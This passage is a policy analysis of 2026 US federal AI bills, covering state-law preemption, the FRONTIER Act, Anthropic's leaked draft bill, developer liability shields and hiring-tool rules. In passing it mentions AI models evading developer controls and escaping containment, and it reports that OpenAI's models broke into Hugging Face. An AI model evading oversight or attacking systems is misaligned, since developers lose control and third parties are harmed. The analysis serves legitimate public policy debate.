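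Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a preemption clause limited to transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. California's training data and watermarking laws seem to fall outside that clause because neither is about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably remain in force too.

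According to the summary, the clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations". The word "new" is puzzling because the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, which already exist. If "new" means later than the federal act, those laws would remain in force alongside it. The sponsors evidently want a single standard, and the bill should state that plainly.

| Concern | 2025 moratorium | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
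|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | State laws blocked, with no substitute | State laws displaced, with no new regulator | State laws replaced by national duties | State laws replaced by national duties and emergency powers |
| Consequential decisions | AI-specific laws blocked; general discrimination law kept | State laws displaced if they unduly burden lawful uses | Kept | Kept |
| Liability | Lawsuits under general law probably kept | No state penalties on developers for others' unlawful acts | Kept, including product liability | Kept under general laws |
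| Copyright | Federal law unchanged; training data summaries blocked | Fair use left to the courts | Federal law unchanged; training data summaries displaced | Apparently unaffected |
| Provenance | State marking laws blocked | State laws displaced if they regulate development | Part of California's law replaced by voluntary standards | Apparently unaffected |

On catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than the laws it would replace. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether they were reducing catastrophic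 risk enough.

The bill would also fix two oddities in California's definitions. It would cover expert help with a cyber weapon as well as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, so it would matter less whether a criminal gang directed the model step by step. According to the summary, developers would also have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt.

But the FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and the responsible official could only *increase* it. Raising it would be the wrong change if most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. California's legislature can at least lower its own threshold. The Act might preempt a state law that covered smaller models, leaving those models outside any frontier safety law. That would depend on whether "frontier AI" in the preemption clause means only models above the threshold.

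The standard for how much risk reduction is enough is also contestable. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its expected loss from catastrophes. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model would pass, although many people would refuse that gamble. The people who bear the loss also may not be the ones who benefit.

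The Senate is less far along. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. As of mid-September they had published no text, so it was unclear how much of the state law on hiring tools or watermarks the bill would override. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of AI safety legislation, which their announcement calls sweeping and bipartisan (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

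All pending bills expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws and Colorado's law on automated decisions take effect two days earlier.

### What the federal government did in 2026

While Congress debated, the Trump administration acted mainly on severe risk. In June, Trump signed an order asking some developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, as Mitchell reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

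On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the voluntary framework works as a licensing system in practice.

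These measures did not help the rejected applicant, but they could easily affect the insurer. If its chatbot had run on one of the withdrawn models, the insurer would have needed a substitute for 19 days and would have had no time to test it for different errors. The insurer's contract with its developer should therefore specify what happens if the government orders a model withdrawn, including whether the developer must offer an older one.

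On discrimination, however, Trump had already told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal theory behind the Workday case. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, but they can expect less help from those agencies.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It covers fewer sources of risk than California's law. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

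The numbers in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a developer must plan for and disclose, even if the danger is years away. The draft instead uses them, together with the word "imminent", to limit when the government may intervene. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without coming near either figure, so the government would probably have had to show that a much worse attack was about to follow before it could block the models.

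The procedure for blocking a model would add a further obstacle. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the judgment of the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the department could itself issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, leaving the developer to challenge it.

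According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic's draft bill would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. Hashim adds that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them later. Only Congress could tighten the rules, because state law would be displaced.

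The draft had some merits. Hashim harshly criticizes the rest of it but praises its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also had good reason to want a court involved, because it had lost two models to an export order in June. A business that depends on a rented model has some interest in that protection too. But the FRONTIER Act provides for quick court review after a block takes effect. Because the danger is imminent by definition, that seems a better protection against arbitrary orders than requiring the government to win in court first.

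A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### A liability shield for developers

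Preemption can also protect developers from liability for harm. The White House framework proposes that states should not penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful conduct. This would fall short of general immunity, because states could still enforce their ordinary laws against developers.

How far this protection would reach depends on the meaning of "penalise" and "someone else". If "penalise" means only fines, victims could still claim damages. If it includes damages, the outcome depends largely on what counts as the conduct of "someone else". If a fraudster used a chatbot to write convincing letters to the insurer's customers, few people would want the developer to pay merely because its model writes well. But if the Denver applicant wins her age discrimination case, the insurer's rejection was unlawful, so the vendor could describe the whole case as another company's unlawful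 conduct, even though its own scoring scheme was partly at fault. On that reading, the framework would displace Colorado's division of fault, and the applicant could lose the vendor's $80,000 share.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, offers a more careful version. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI tool to serve a client, though a patient could still sue the doctor. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documentation and the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and keep them up to date.

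The bargain makes sense if the professional can catch the error. A doctor can check a suggested dose against a reference book, but a recruiter who sees one score at a time can't discover a bias against older applicants, however much documentation the developer publishes. Shielding the developers of such tools from liability would make the company least able to find the fault pay for it.

By contrast, the Obernolte and Trahan draft expressly kept product liability claims, and the senators' September proposal would add to developers' liability. So far Congress has shown little interest in a broad liability shield, but a preemption clause could still create one if its drafters use a word like "requirements" and forget to preserve ordinary lawsuits.

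### Whether one national rule would help deployers

Supporters of preemption argue that a company shouldn't have to follow a different AI law in every state. Obernolte and Trahan made this case in an opinion article, noting that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They were writing about frontier developers, but differing state laws burden deployers more.

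The three frontier safety laws share most of their definitions. Where they differ, developers can often follow the strictest rule, for example by reporting every incident within New York's shorter deadline. The developers these laws cover are also very large companies with legal departments.

The insurer can't follow only the strictest rule on hiring tools, because the rules require different things. Colorado requires an explanation after a rejection, while California's rules, where they apply, require details in advance. Since 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of many hiring tools, covering sex, race and ethnicity but not age. Passing that audit doesn't help the insurer meet Colorado's requirement. A company with 200 staff that hires in the same places has nearly the same legal work, but only a tenth of the insurer's workforce to spread the cost over.

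The leading federal bills would unify the rules for developers, where the patchwork of state laws costs least, and leave the rules for deployers as they are. The reason is partly political, since a bill that also displaced state laws on hiring would lose many of the Democratic votes it needs.

Opponents of broad preemption reply that deployers would still face legal risk if these rules were removed without a substitute. Under the 2025 moratorium, an employer in Colorado could still have been sued for discrimination, but the vendor would have had no statutory duty to give the employer documentation or warn it about updates. Both sides would have spent several years and paid many legal bills before a judge told them what the law required. The Workday case began in 2023 and still hasn't established whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

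This reply is strong, though it somewhat overstates what would be lost today. Colorado's rules haven't taken effect, and they don't require anyone to test for bias. Deployers could also obtain documentation by contract if they had enough bargaining power, but a small employer buying a standard subscription usually doesn't.

Federal credit law offers a better model than either a ban or fifty separate notices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to act on an application, and must give a rejected applicant specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. The act displaces state laws that conflict with it but not those that give applicants more protection. Congress could require a similar notice for hiring software, along with documentation from the vendor and a test for bias by age, sex and race. To give employers one set of paperwork, Congress would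 also have to displace overlapping state notice requirements. The main bill in Congress on algorithmic bias, the AI Civil Rights Act, would require independent testing but leave stricter state laws in place. It would therefore help applicants more than it would simplify employers' work.
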